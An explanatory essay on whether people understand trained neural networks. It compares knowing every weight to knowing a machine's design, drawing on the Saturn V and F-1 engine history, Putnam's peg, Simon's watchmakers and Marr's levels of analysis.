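# Understanding engineered machines and trained neural networks: design knowledge against complete material detail

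## The comparison between a rocket and a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training finds these numbers from examples, so people do not choose them. Most of what people now call AI, including the language models behind chatbots, runs on such networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it exactly, but many researchers say that nobody understands how these networks do what they do.

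Engineers usually know a machine's design but not its complete material detail. The engineers of the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that carried the Apollo astronauts towards the Moon, did not know the position of every atom in it or the grain of the metal along every weld, yet people credit them with understanding it. The owner of a trained network can print out every parameter without being able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. If the engineers understand the rocket and the owner does not understand the network, then a complete inventory of a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it.

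A *Guardian* editorial of New Year's Day 2019, quoted at length in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), made a similar comparison with a passenger jet. When an airliner crashes, investigators can in theory reconstruct each small step towards the crash and explain why it led to the next, and programmers can debug conventional software the same way. The editorial claimed that nobody can do this for neural networks "even in principle". That claim is stronger than necessary, because the puzzle remains even if nobody can do it only at present.

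Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that after training the network consists of millions of numbers. They could inspect any of these numbers, but could explain how the network sorts images only by pointing to the numbers and the arithmetic. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, had already listed more of what is known about a trained network, including every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the rule that trained it and every example it received. Yet understanding "still eludes us", they wrote. They were addressing neuroscientists, who at the pace of 2015 would have waited more than a century to record from every neuron in a full mammalian circuit, while someone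 with a trained network can get the equivalent data almost immediately.

### What is inside a network

The basic part of a network is a unit (or "neuron", after a loose resemblance to brain cells). A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with one further number, the bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative sums with zero. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.2. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the unit computes

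0.5 × 3 + (−0.25) × 2 + 0.2 = 1.2

and outputs 1.2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −0.3 and the unit outputs zero.

The weights and the bias are the unit's parameters, and people often say "weights" for all of them. The parameters stay the same for every input. The 1.2 is an activation, an intermediate number computed for one input and replaced when the unit processes the next.

A network consists of many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer's inputs might stand for the brightness of pixels or for fragments of words. The last layer's outputs might be scores for "cat" and "dog", or for each word that could come next in a sentence. The arrangement of layers and operations is called the architecture. Modern language models add a few other operations, none much harder than the sum above, but there are a great many of them. *Language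 Models* (2023), a beginner's guide, puts the number of parameters in the trillions.

Nobody knows how to choose good values for so many parameters in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, training therefore starts with random values and adjusts them slightly after each attempt at the task. The usual method is gradient descent, and the single unit is enough to show how it works.

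Suppose that the right answer for the inputs 3 and 2 is 2.0. The unit gave 1.2. A loss function turns the error into a single number for training to reduce. Here the loss is the square of the error, which is 0.64. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. For the first weight the rate is 2 × (1.2 − 2.0) × 3, or −4.8. For the second weight it is −3.2, and for the bias −1.6. All three rates are negative, so raising any of the parameters slightly would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its rate. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.548 and −0.218 and the bias becomes 0.216. The same inputs now give 1.424, and the loss has roughly halved, to 0.33.

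Training repeats this step many times, adjusting all the parameters at once and using many examples. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, which it attempts trillions of times. The method needs a rate of change for every parameter, so networks are built from operations that have one, called differentiable functions. Nobody has to decide what a unit is for in order to set its parameters. The new weight of 0.548, for example, came from an error, an input and a step size.

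### What people choose and what training sets

Engineers make many decisions about a trained network. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists what they deliver during a project: a labelled dataset, an architecture, and a "learning configuration" that covers the loss function, the step size, the maximum number of steps and even the random seeds and software versions. It lists the trained weights separately. People choose the whole training recipe, which consists of the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, although they often choose data by collecting far more than anyone will read. Training sets the weights, which together with the user's input determine the activations.

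Lillicrap and Kording find the same division in the papers that introduced two famous networks, the image classifier AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo. The papers describe the architecture, the loss and the learning rule with small equations and formal recipes. They can only name a source for the data, which supplies the great bulk of the information in the weights.

The recipe also does not determine which network comes out. Training normally involves some randomness, and Wolfram notes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that repeated runs produce a different network each time. Someone who knows the recipe perfectly therefore knows how to get a network that does the job, but may know little about the particular network that results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, made a related point on the television programme *60 Minutes*, in an exchange Shen reproduces in *When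 the Machine Learns Too Well*. When the interviewer suggested that people had designed the system, Hinton disagreed and said they had designed the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution.

### Goal, algorithm and implementation

The most common account of what is left to know about a network, once its owner has the recipe and all the weights, comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that anyone who wants to understand a system that processes information has to describe it at three levels. (An earlier version, by Marr and Poggio in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, but the three-level version became standard.) The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation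 level covers what physically carries out the procedure.

The blogger kripken, who works in computer science and neuroscience, explains the levels with a chess program of the traditional kind, one that programmers wrote line by line:

- **Goal:** given a position, pick the move most likely to win the game.
- **Algorithm:** look the position up in a list of memorised ones, or calculate some moves ahead, check captures first, and score the resulting positions by counting 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook.
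- **Implementation:** code in C++ or Python, which a computer turns into binary instructions and runs on a processor.

Many algorithms can achieve the same goal, and each can run on many kinds of hardware. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a cash register, whose goal is addition. It could add in decimal or in binary, and either procedure could run on cogs or on silicon.

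The middle level matters most to someone who has to deal with the machine. Suppose that kripken's program looks only three moves ahead. An opponent who knows this can prepare a threat that takes four moves, and the program will not react in time. If the program relies entirely on memorised positions, a few odd moves will lead to a position it has not memorised. Knowing only that the program plays chess does not reveal these weaknesses. The binary code does contain this information, in a sense, but an opponent with access to the code would search it for this kind of fact and ignore nearly everything else.

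Marr wrote that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. He was warning brain scientists against studying the bottom level alone. As kripken admits, the levels are a simplification, because each has levels inside it and the borders between them blur. He et al. add that no single level gives the whole picture.

For a trained network, the bottom level is fully visible. The top level is a little harder than it looks. The training objective was to predict the next word, but knowing this helps little in predicting what a language model will do with a request nobody has made before. The middle level is the hardest, because people who train a network to play chess do not tell it whether to memorise or to calculate, or how far ahead to look. In *do we understand how neural networks*, the blogger segyges writes that he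 knows what problem the computer had to solve, and knows that it found some solution because the model will write him a poem that scans, but he has almost no idea what the solution is.

### Material and design descriptions

A material description lists what a system consists of, part by part or number by number, but not what the parts do for the whole. A design description covers what each part contributes, how the parts are arranged, and why that arrangement works.

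A very small network can be given both a complete material description and a design description. Two units take the same two inputs, and a third unit takes their outputs. There are no biases, and negative sums become zero as before. The first unit has weights of 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, and the third 1 and 1. That completes the material description. In the design description, the first unit outputs the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, and the second unit outputs the amount by which the second exceeds the first. At least one of these is always zero, so their sum is the distance between the two inputs. For example, the network gives 3 for inputs of 7 and 4, in either order. A reader who has the design description can see straight away that if the second unit failed, the answer would still be right whenever the first input was larger, and would otherwise be zero.

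The six weights fix everything the network does, so the design description neither contradicts nor adds to them, and a patient reader could work it out from them. This takes a minute with six weights, but nobody can do it by hand with billions, and the units of a larger network may not have such clear functions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a single parameter may contribute to many concepts and that a single concept may be spread over many parameters. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that tries to recover the procedures inside networks, told Wiblin in an interview that the mathematics is known exactly, but "we just don't know what it means".

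In *Reading Made-Up Minds*, osteele observes that a compiled program is also a wall of meaningless numbers, but somebody wrote the source code that produced them. Whoever designs a machine already has a description of the design, because they needed one to build it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. The site offers no evidence for this strong claim, but the general point is fair, since people who write a program by hand seldom include a part without some idea of what it is for. A trained network's weights were never compiled from source code. osteele also warns that nobody being able to write the weights by hand does not show that nobody can come to understand them. Engineers who lack the source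 code of an ordinary program do sometimes reconstruct it.

### Three questions in one

The rocket and the network differ in more than one way, and the comparison tends to run together three questions that need separate answers.

Knowing a network's weights and knowing a rocket's atoms are different levels of knowledge about a machine. The owner of a network does not know the position of every atom in the processor, just as a rocket engineer did not know the position of every atom in the fuel tank, and has no use for the information. A list of weights is closer to a full set of dimensions for every part of the rocket, without labels or any explanation of what the parts do. It is therefore no failing in the rocket's engineers that they did not know the atoms' positions, or in AI researchers if they cannot explain a network weight by weight. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*,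 published in AI Frontiers, remarks that few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

The comparison also depends on who has the knowledge. "The engineers understood the Saturn V" is a statement about an organisation, and it could be true even if no single engineer understood the whole rocket. The personal web page *How do you eat an elephant?* argues that nobody on a large project, including the chief architects, ever sees all of it, and that this is why new aircraft and rockets need so many test flights. It concludes that it is unremarkable for AI engineers not to understand their product. The parallel seems to hold only partly. An engineer who does not know why a valve is there can usually find a colleague or a drawing that explains it, but a researcher who does not know why a weight is 0.548 has no such source to consult.

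Finally, the same knowledge of a system can be ample for one purpose and useless for another. Knowing how far ahead a chess program looks helps a player beat it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe is far more useful than the weights for building a better network next year. Promising that a system will never do a certain thing requires more knowledge. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI is not used in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications because its developers cannot fully set the limits of its behaviour, a problem he blames on the opacity of the systems. People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks may have different purposes in mind.

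Some of the disagreement is real, though. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, hold that people understand these networks because people designed and built them. Hinton and *If Anyone Builds It* hold that people do not understand them, because training, rather than any person, found the procedures the networks follow.

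## Philosophical accounts: why a design description can explain what a material description does not

In the 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used the example of a peg to argue that a complete physical account of a thing can fail to explain what the thing does. A wooden board has two holes, a square one an inch on each side and a round one an inch across. The peg, a cube 15/16 of an inch on each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one, and Putnam asked why.

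A little geometry is enough to answer him. The peg is 1/16 of an inch narrower than the square hole, so it fits. It can't pass through the round hole because opposite corners of its face are 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, apart, which is too far to fit inside the circle. Turning the peg doesn't help, because a cube seen from any angle is at least that wide at its widest.

A complete material description would list the position and motion of each of the more than 10²³ atoms in the wooden peg, and of every atom in the board. With these lists and the laws of physics, a large enough computer could calculate that the peg gets stuck in the round hole. But the lists have no entry for a corner or a diagonal, and the figure of 1.33 inches appears nowhere in them. The computer's user would learn only that this peg does not go through this hole, and would have to start the calculation again for a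 steel peg or a slightly narrower one.

Putnam concluded that the atomic account does not explain the fit, though Sober (1999) reports in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that he did not mind if people called it a "terrible" explanation instead. The geometric account would hold "whether the peg consists of molecules, or continuous rigid substance, or whatever" (Putnam, quoted by Haug in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*). Philosophers call a property multiply realizable if, like the peg's shape, it can arise from many different materials.

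### Too much explanation, or none

Sober thinks that Putnam confused explaining too much with not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits one hole and not the other because it is green, since the colour has no effect on the fit, but the atoms do have an effect. A defender of Putnam might reply that the atoms are no more relevant than the colour, because a peg with the same dimensions but different atoms or a different colour would give the same result. Sober answers that the reverse comparison, in which every atom stays the same and the size changes, makes no sense, because a peg with all its atoms in the same places is the same size. So the comparison can't show that the size is a cause and the atoms are not. Sober also points out that even if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, the chemistry would still help explain why smoking causes cancer.

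In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg had made a milder objection to an earlier version of the argument, that one could accept the atomic account as an explanation of the fit and deny only that it is a revealing one.

Sober seems to be right about this, which leaves a more modest version of Putnam's claim. The atomic account includes everything the fit depends on, but it doesn't separate the few facts that matter from the enormous number that don't, and somebody who wants to make another peg needs to know which facts matter.

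Haug defends this more modest claim without assuming that pegs can be made of different things. This is an advantage because several philosophers now doubt that multiple realizability is as widespread as people had assumed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*. If a very loud shout of the word "shatter" breaks a wine glass, the pitch and loudness explain the break, and the meaning of the word does not. Similarly, the only relevant quantities for the peg and the hole are the length of the square's side and the diameter of the circle. The atomic account adds others, such as the kinds of bond between the atoms and the angles between those bonds, but people can discover and confirm that a peg of this size will not go through the round hole without knowing any of these.

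The geometric explanation does assume one fact about the material, that the peg and the board are rigid. A cube of jelly with the same dimensions would go through the round hole if pushed. Haug and Lugg both include rigidity in the explanation. Rigidity depends on the bonds between the atoms, but the explanation only has to state that the peg and the board are rigid, and Haug notes that a single quantity, force per unit of distance, is enough to express stiffness. A design description therefore contains material facts too, usually as a short summary of many details.

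### Machines and the laws of physics

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) that physics and chemistry cannot account for machines. People build a machine by shaping parts and fitting them together so that they jointly serve a purpose. The metal would obey the laws of physics in any shape. Its shape is what physicists call a boundary condition, a circumstance that the laws operate within but do not determine. For example, when Galileo rolled balls down a slope, he chose the angle, and the laws of mechanics governed how the balls rolled.

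A machine is therefore under what Polanyi called dual control. The laws of nature govern what its materials do, and the design restricts the materials so that they do something useful. When the machine breaks, the same laws still govern its materials, but the design no longer restricts them, so physics alone does not distinguish a working engine from a wrecked one. Polanyi added that a physical map of a machine is meaningless until the reader guesses how it works and what it is for.

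Lugg's reply to Putnam also counts against Polanyi's argument. The pressure of a gas depends on its container as well as its molecules, and the laws governing the molecules do not determine the container's size, yet nobody concludes that physics cannot explain gases. Polanyi had tried to deal with such cases by distinguishing two types of boundary. A cook is interested in the soup and not in the saucepan that bounds it, whereas someone who studies a machine is interested in the boundary itself. But this distinction depends on people's interests, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he wanted.

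The laws of physics leave a machine's shape open, but a full material description, which lists the positions of all its atoms, does not. Polanyi's argument therefore can't show that such a list omits anything physical. The list does omit the machine's purpose, and without a purpose nobody can say which states of the machine count as working. The owner of a trained network is in much the same position as someone with this list. Every network with that architecture uses the same arithmetic, and the owner has all the weights that make this network a particular one.

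The philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers describe technical artefacts as having a dual nature. A screwdriver is a physical object with a certain structure, and it also has a function, which it has because of what people intend and do. The structure alone does not determine the function, since a screwdriver is also well shaped for opening paint tins, and many different tools can drive a screw, so the function does not determine the structure either. A design description has to show how an object with this structure can perform that function.

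### Systems that people can study in pieces

A connection of this kind is much easier to find in some systems than in others. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, organisations and early AI, tried to explain why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. If he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current assembly.

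If each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the probability that Tempus adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 44 in a million on Simon's figures. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes each at the first attempt about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

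This is roughly double the right figure, because Simon counted only five parts per attempt for Hora, although most of Hora's attempts reach the full ten. Counting refitted parts, Tempus fits about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000, which doesn't change Simon's conclusion.

The same structure helps a person understand a system. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. During those days, one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens.

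Simon called systems like this nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period depends on them only through some overall quantity, such as the average temperature of the room next door. Someone studying the building can work out what happens in one room, summarise it in a number, and then ignore its cubicles.

Separate parts also make searching easier. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a thief would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. An engineer looking for a fault gets a similar advantage when parts can be tested separately.

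Simon wrote that systems lacking this structure, if they exist, may largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would mean keeping track of more interactions than anyone can remember or calculate. He thought such systems were rare, since systems built from stable pieces arise much faster. But he admitted that they might seem rare partly because people fail to notice or understand them.

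His reason for thinking them rare hardly applies to trained networks. Tempus fails because an unfinished watch falls apart. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time and keeps the progress it has made, so it doesn't need stable pieces the way Hora does. A network might still be nearly decomposable, but the watchmaker story gives no reason to expect it.

Simon also distinguished state descriptions, which are like blueprints, from process descriptions, which are like recipes. A circle can be described as the set of points at a given distance from a centre, or as what you get by fixing one arm of a compass and swinging the other all the way round. In his view, solving a problem usually means starting with a blueprint of what you want and looking for a recipe that will produce it. People who train a network have the opposite problem, because they have an excellent recipe and want a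 blueprint of what it produced.

A short description may not be available. Simon described a square of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming each block that recurred, but if the letters had no pattern, the square would have been its own simplest description.

### Functions and faults

A chess player who knows exactly how a computer's chess program works can usually predict its next move without looking inside the machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the design stance. It works if the machine does what its design requires.

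To predict how a broken machine will behave, people usually take what Dennett called the physical stance and reason from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) gives the example of a wet match. Knowing what matches are for leads you to expect a flame, and you need to know something about water to see why there isn't one. An engineer who knows only the design therefore cannot repair the machine, but the design helps greatly by narrowing down which physical facts to check. Dennett's remaining option, treating a chess computer as though it wanted to win, requires no knowledge of how the computer works.

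Dennett left open how a design description assigns jobs to parts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the whole system. To explain that ability, one breaks it down into simpler abilities of the parts and shows how these combine to produce it. The design description in the previous section explained in this way how the six-weight network can find a distance.

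An analysis of this kind does not mention a designer. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the aim is to explain what a system can do now, not how a part came to be there, but argues that considering the history would solve some problems. Nobody chose the weights of a trained network, but if Cummins is right, the lack of a designer does not by itself rule out a design description.

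This account has trouble explaining broken parts. If a valve's function is what it contributes, a jammed valve contributes nothing and so seems to have no function to fail at. One solution is to compare the valve with what the analysis requires of a part in that position. But then nobody can call anything a fault without first having the analysis. A network's owner who has no such analysis can see that an answer is wrong, but can't say which part went wrong, or even whether any part did.

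### Four tests of understanding

A person can have a description without being able to use it. Two philosophers of science tie understanding to abilities rather than to having a description. James Woodward holds that a good causal explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

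De Regt's condition deals with the case of somebody who has a complete material description and unlimited computing power, and so could answer any what-if question by brute force. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, writes that only such a being, who knew every variable and condition, could completely understand a phenomenon, and he concludes that scientific explanations are always incomplete. No engineer meets that standard, but the owner of a small network comes close, because they can change a weight, run the network again and get the exact answer. This is an experiment, though, and they could do it without understanding the network. A test of understanding has to require the person to give the answer, and a reason for it, before running the machine.

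With this condition, the accounts above suggest that someone who understands a machine should be able to do four things, which the peg example illustrates.

1. Answer what-if questions. A cube of 0.7 inches would go through both holes, because its diagonal is 0.99 inches.
2. Locate a fault. If the peg starts to stick in the square hole, the likely causes are that damp has swollen the wood or that something has roughened the edge of the hole. Nobody needs to check the paint colour.
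3. Replace a part. This requires knowing the conditions that a substitute has to meet, which engineers call the interface. An aluminium cube of the same size will do.
4. Build a working variant. Suppose that somebody wants one peg that nearly fills either hole. A cylinder just under an inch long and just under an inch across will fill the round hole end-on and the square hole sideways.

The geometry also shows that no rigid peg can pass through the round hole but not the square one, because the circle fits inside the square. Someone with only the list of atoms could test pegs for years without learning this.

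A group can pass these tests even if no single member could. A person can pass a test partially, or pass one and fail another. For example, a mechanic may be able to replace a part that she could not have designed.

The fourth test needs particular care with trained networks, because a team can produce a network that does something new just by changing the data and retraining. A variant is evidence that the team understands the network itself only if they deliberately changed its workings and said beforehand what the change would do.

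### Why a feeling of understanding is not enough

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people's reports of how well they understand a machine are unreliable, even for household objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

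In several versions of the experiment, people gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Because people rated themselves, the drop shows a loss of confidence and doesn't directly measure how much they knew. General embarrassment at a hard task doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, though, because people overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* likewise reports a larger illusion for mechanisms than for recalling a film or making an international phone call.

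One likely reason is that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that the English question "How does this work?" covers both. Someone who asks it while struggling to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

These experiments count against a careless version of the view that a design description is enough, because a design description can leave out too much. Almost everybody knows that the slider on a zip joins two rows of teeth. That description is correct and is enough for using a zip, but it doesn't explain why a zip with a worn slider comes open again behind the slider. This happens because a worn slider no longer presses the teeth together hard enough.

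*Understanding, fast and shallow* adds that researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as in novices. An engineer's confidence about a rocket, or a programmer's about a network, is therefore weak evidence that they understand it, much weaker than their performance on one of the four tests.

### What a design description may leave out

According to Sober, Putnam agreed with the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". In engineering, a part's tolerance is how much it can vary without causing trouble. By the same reasoning, a design description may omit a material fact if that fact could vary, over the whole range likely to occur in manufacture and use, without changing how well the machine does its job. If some variation within that range would make a difference, the description must include the fact, at least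 by stating a limit.

Under the rule, we can leave the position of every atom out of the description of the peg. We can also leave out its exact width, because any rigid cube with an edge between about 0.71 inches and just under an inch gives the same result with these two holes. The description still has to include that the peg is rigid and that its width is between those limits.

Which details are irrelevant depends on the job and the conditions. The chemistry of the wood doesn't affect the fit as long as the peg stays rigid, but it matters a great deal if the board also has to survive a fire. A wooden peg that fits well in a dry room may swell by more than 1/16 of an inch in a wet one. Similarly, a rocket engineer can ignore the grain of the metal along a weld only while the weld is stronger than its load requires.

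Small variations can also add up. If a machine contains a stack of ten plates, and each is allowed to be 0.01 inches too thick, the stack may be 0.1 inches too tall even though every plate passes inspection. Whether that matters depends on what the stack is for and what has to fit above it, which nobody can learn by examining a single plate.

Engineers don't have to derive any of this from the atoms. They can measure how stiff a batch of wood is, just as anyone can find that the peg does not fit the round hole without knowing about molecules. But the measurements cover only the conditions the engineers tested, and a detail that was safe to ignore in those conditions may matter in others.

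The rule also applies to a network's weights, but the owner learns little from it. The six-weight network gives 3 for inputs of 7 and 4. If one of the first unit's weights changes from −1 to −0.99, the answer becomes 3.04, which may be close enough. The owner of a large network could find by trial and error that many of its weights can change by this much without harm. They would then know how precisely to store the weights, but not what any of the units is for.

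## The historical record: what the Saturn V's engineers understood and what they did not

The Saturn V's engineers left an enormous number of material facts out of their description of the rocket, and they were usually right to. NASA's records show a few occasions when they were wrong. The records also show that the people who built the first-stage engines could only partly explain why the engines burned smoothly.

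### The rocket by function

A rocket has to carry its own propellant, and an empty tank is dead weight. The Saturn V therefore had three stages and dropped each one after use. The first stage lifted the rocket off the ground with five F-1 engines, which burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The second stage had five smaller J-2 engines, which burned liquid hydrogen instead of kerosene. Hydrogen gave 40 percent more thrust per pound, according to the National Academies' *Engineering and the Advancement of Human Welfare*. The third stage had one J-2, which had to start twice because the spacecraft coasted around the Earth for an hour and a half before leaving for the Moon. The instrument unit sat above the third stage, and its computers guided the rocket and controlled the separation of the stages, according to *Building the Saturn V*.

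This description includes no alloys or dimensions, but it is enough to answer some what-if questions. For example, if the third stage's engine failed to start a second time, the spacecraft would be stuck in Earth orbit.

NASA's official history, Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980), describes the F-1 engine in the same way, at the next level of detail. A turbopump forces fuel and oxygen through the injector, a metal plate about a metre across with 3,700 holes for fuel and 2,600 for oxygen, into a chamber where they burn. A small separate burner, the gas generator, makes the hot gas that drives the pump's turbine. About 70 percent of the fuel first cools the chamber wall by flowing down and back up through the tubes that form it. The rest goes straight to the injector, so that the pump doesn't have to push all the fuel through the tubes. The turbine runs at 816°C and the oxygen pump at −184°C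 on the same shaft, so the designers put the fuel pump between them.

### What ten more tonnes would do

Engineers can work out how much speed a stage adds from the rocket equation:

velocity gain = exhaust velocity × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the exhaust velocity is the speed at which gas leaves the engines.

NASA gives the mass of the whole rocket as 6.5 million pounds, or about 2,950 tonnes. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993), which collects the engine's test records, reports that each F-1 burned 797 kilograms of fuel and 1,808 kilograms of oxygen a second, so five engines burned about 13 tonnes a second. If all five burn for 150 seconds, a round figure, they use about 1,950 tonnes and leave about 1,000 tonnes, most of it the upper stages and the spacecraft.

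Engineers usually state exhaust velocity indirectly, as a specific impulse in seconds, which they multiply by 9.81 to get metres per second. The F-1's specific impulse was 265.4 seconds at sea level, so its exhaust velocity was about 2,600 metres per second. The velocity gain is then

2,600 × ln(2,950 / 1,000) = 2,813 metres per second.

This is an approximation, because the exhaust velocity rises to about 2,990 metres per second in thin air, and gravity and air resistance slow the rocket as it climbs.

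Now add ten tonnes to the payload. The starting mass becomes 2,960 tonnes and the final mass 1,010 tonnes:

2,600 × ln(2,960 / 1,010) = 2,796 metres per second.

The first stage therefore adds 17 metres per second less than before. To make up the difference, it would have to burn another 19.5 tonnes of propellant, which would take about a second and a half, and the tanks would need room for it.

An engineer needs only three quantities to answer this question, and can do so before anyone builds the rocket. But the only property of the payload in the equation is its mass, so the result is the same for ten tonnes of scrap as for a ten-tonne lunar lander. The difference between the two turned out to matter on the second flight.

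### Combustion instability in the F-1 engine

NASA wanted a conservative design for the F-1 and told Rocketdyne, which built the engine, to rely on proven fuels and components. Bilstein quotes a Rocketdyne executive who called the result "a big dumb engine". But each F-1 had to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, several times more than earlier engines, and at that size combustion became unstable.

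Combustion instability is a feedback between pressure and burning. If the pressure rises in one part of the chamber, it changes how the propellants spray, mix and burn there, and the uneven burning can push the pressure up further. In the F-1, this usually produced a pressure wave that spun round the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine programme, told NASA that an unstable engine would burn through its chamber in milliseconds.

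Rocketdyne first based the injector on those of its smaller engines. Oefelein and Yang report that 20 of 44 full-scale tests between January 1959 and May 1960 became unstable without provocation, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. A version based on the injector of the H-1, a smaller engine that had done better, also failed. The engineers didn't know enough about why the H-1's injector worked to build a larger one that worked.

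On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed an F-1 engine on the test stand, and it later destroyed two more. Wernher von Braun directed the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Huntsville responsible for the rocket. That November he wrote to headquarters that ten years of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the process, so the industry had taken "almost a completely empirical approach". He complained that it was slow and expensive. Engineers also learned little from it, because a cure for one engine usually didn't work on another.

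By then Rocketdyne and Marshall had already begun Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966 and accounted for about 2,000 of the F-1's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests. They tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, the copper dividers that stick out from the injector's face and split it into compartments. Over 90 percent of the tests used one hole pattern or a modification of it, with 13 compartments.

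The engineers tested for instability by setting off a small explosive charge inside the running engine and timing how long the engine took to settle. Waiting for instability to arise by chance would have taken hundreds of firings to gather useful statistics. The standard charge held 13.5 grains of powder, a little under a gram, and produced a pressure swing about as large as the average pressure in the chamber. In early tests the oscillation lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds, according to Bilstein, while the final design settled in less than 100.

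Theory did contribute to the cure. Researchers at Princeton had found that a spinning wave keeps going more easily if the propellants burn close to the injector. If the fuel came out more slowly, in larger drops, it would take longer to evaporate and would burn further away. Rocketdyne's engineers tried this by widening the fuel holes while keeping the total flow the same. In one injector with holes 4.04 millimetres across, combustion had shown no tendency to settle after a disturbance. With 7.14-millimetre holes it settled in 420 milliseconds on average, and with 8.89-millimetre holes in 200 milliseconds, though the times varied enormously from test to test.

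The engineers could infer from the theory that the holes should be larger, but not how large to make them or what side effects would follow. The larger holes produced bursts of oscillation that died down and then started again, and later changes caused a persistent buzz. A flared ring round the edge of the injector, together with baffles, stopped the oscillations in under 20 milliseconds, but lowered the specific impulse to 239.1 seconds. By the rocket equation, this would have reduced the velocity gained from the first stage by about 275 metres per second, sixteen times the reduction from carrying ten extra tonnes of payload.

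The engineers also had a theoretical reason to expect baffles to help, since baffles obstruct waves that travel across the chamber. Oscillations never died out on their own in any F-1 injector without baffles. But Oefelein and Yang found no consistent connection between the number of compartments and how well an engine damped its oscillations. The idea that baffles worked by sheltering small flames, which kept the rest alight, was still conjecture.

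The flight injector received official approval in January 1965. Two years later William Brennan of Rocketdyne told a professional audience that the causes of combustion instability were "still not completely understood". Yet by NASA's count, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 rockets without any instability. In 1976 the propulsion engineer John Sloop compared combustion instability to knock in a car engine, which engineers had learned to deal with but nobody fully understood.

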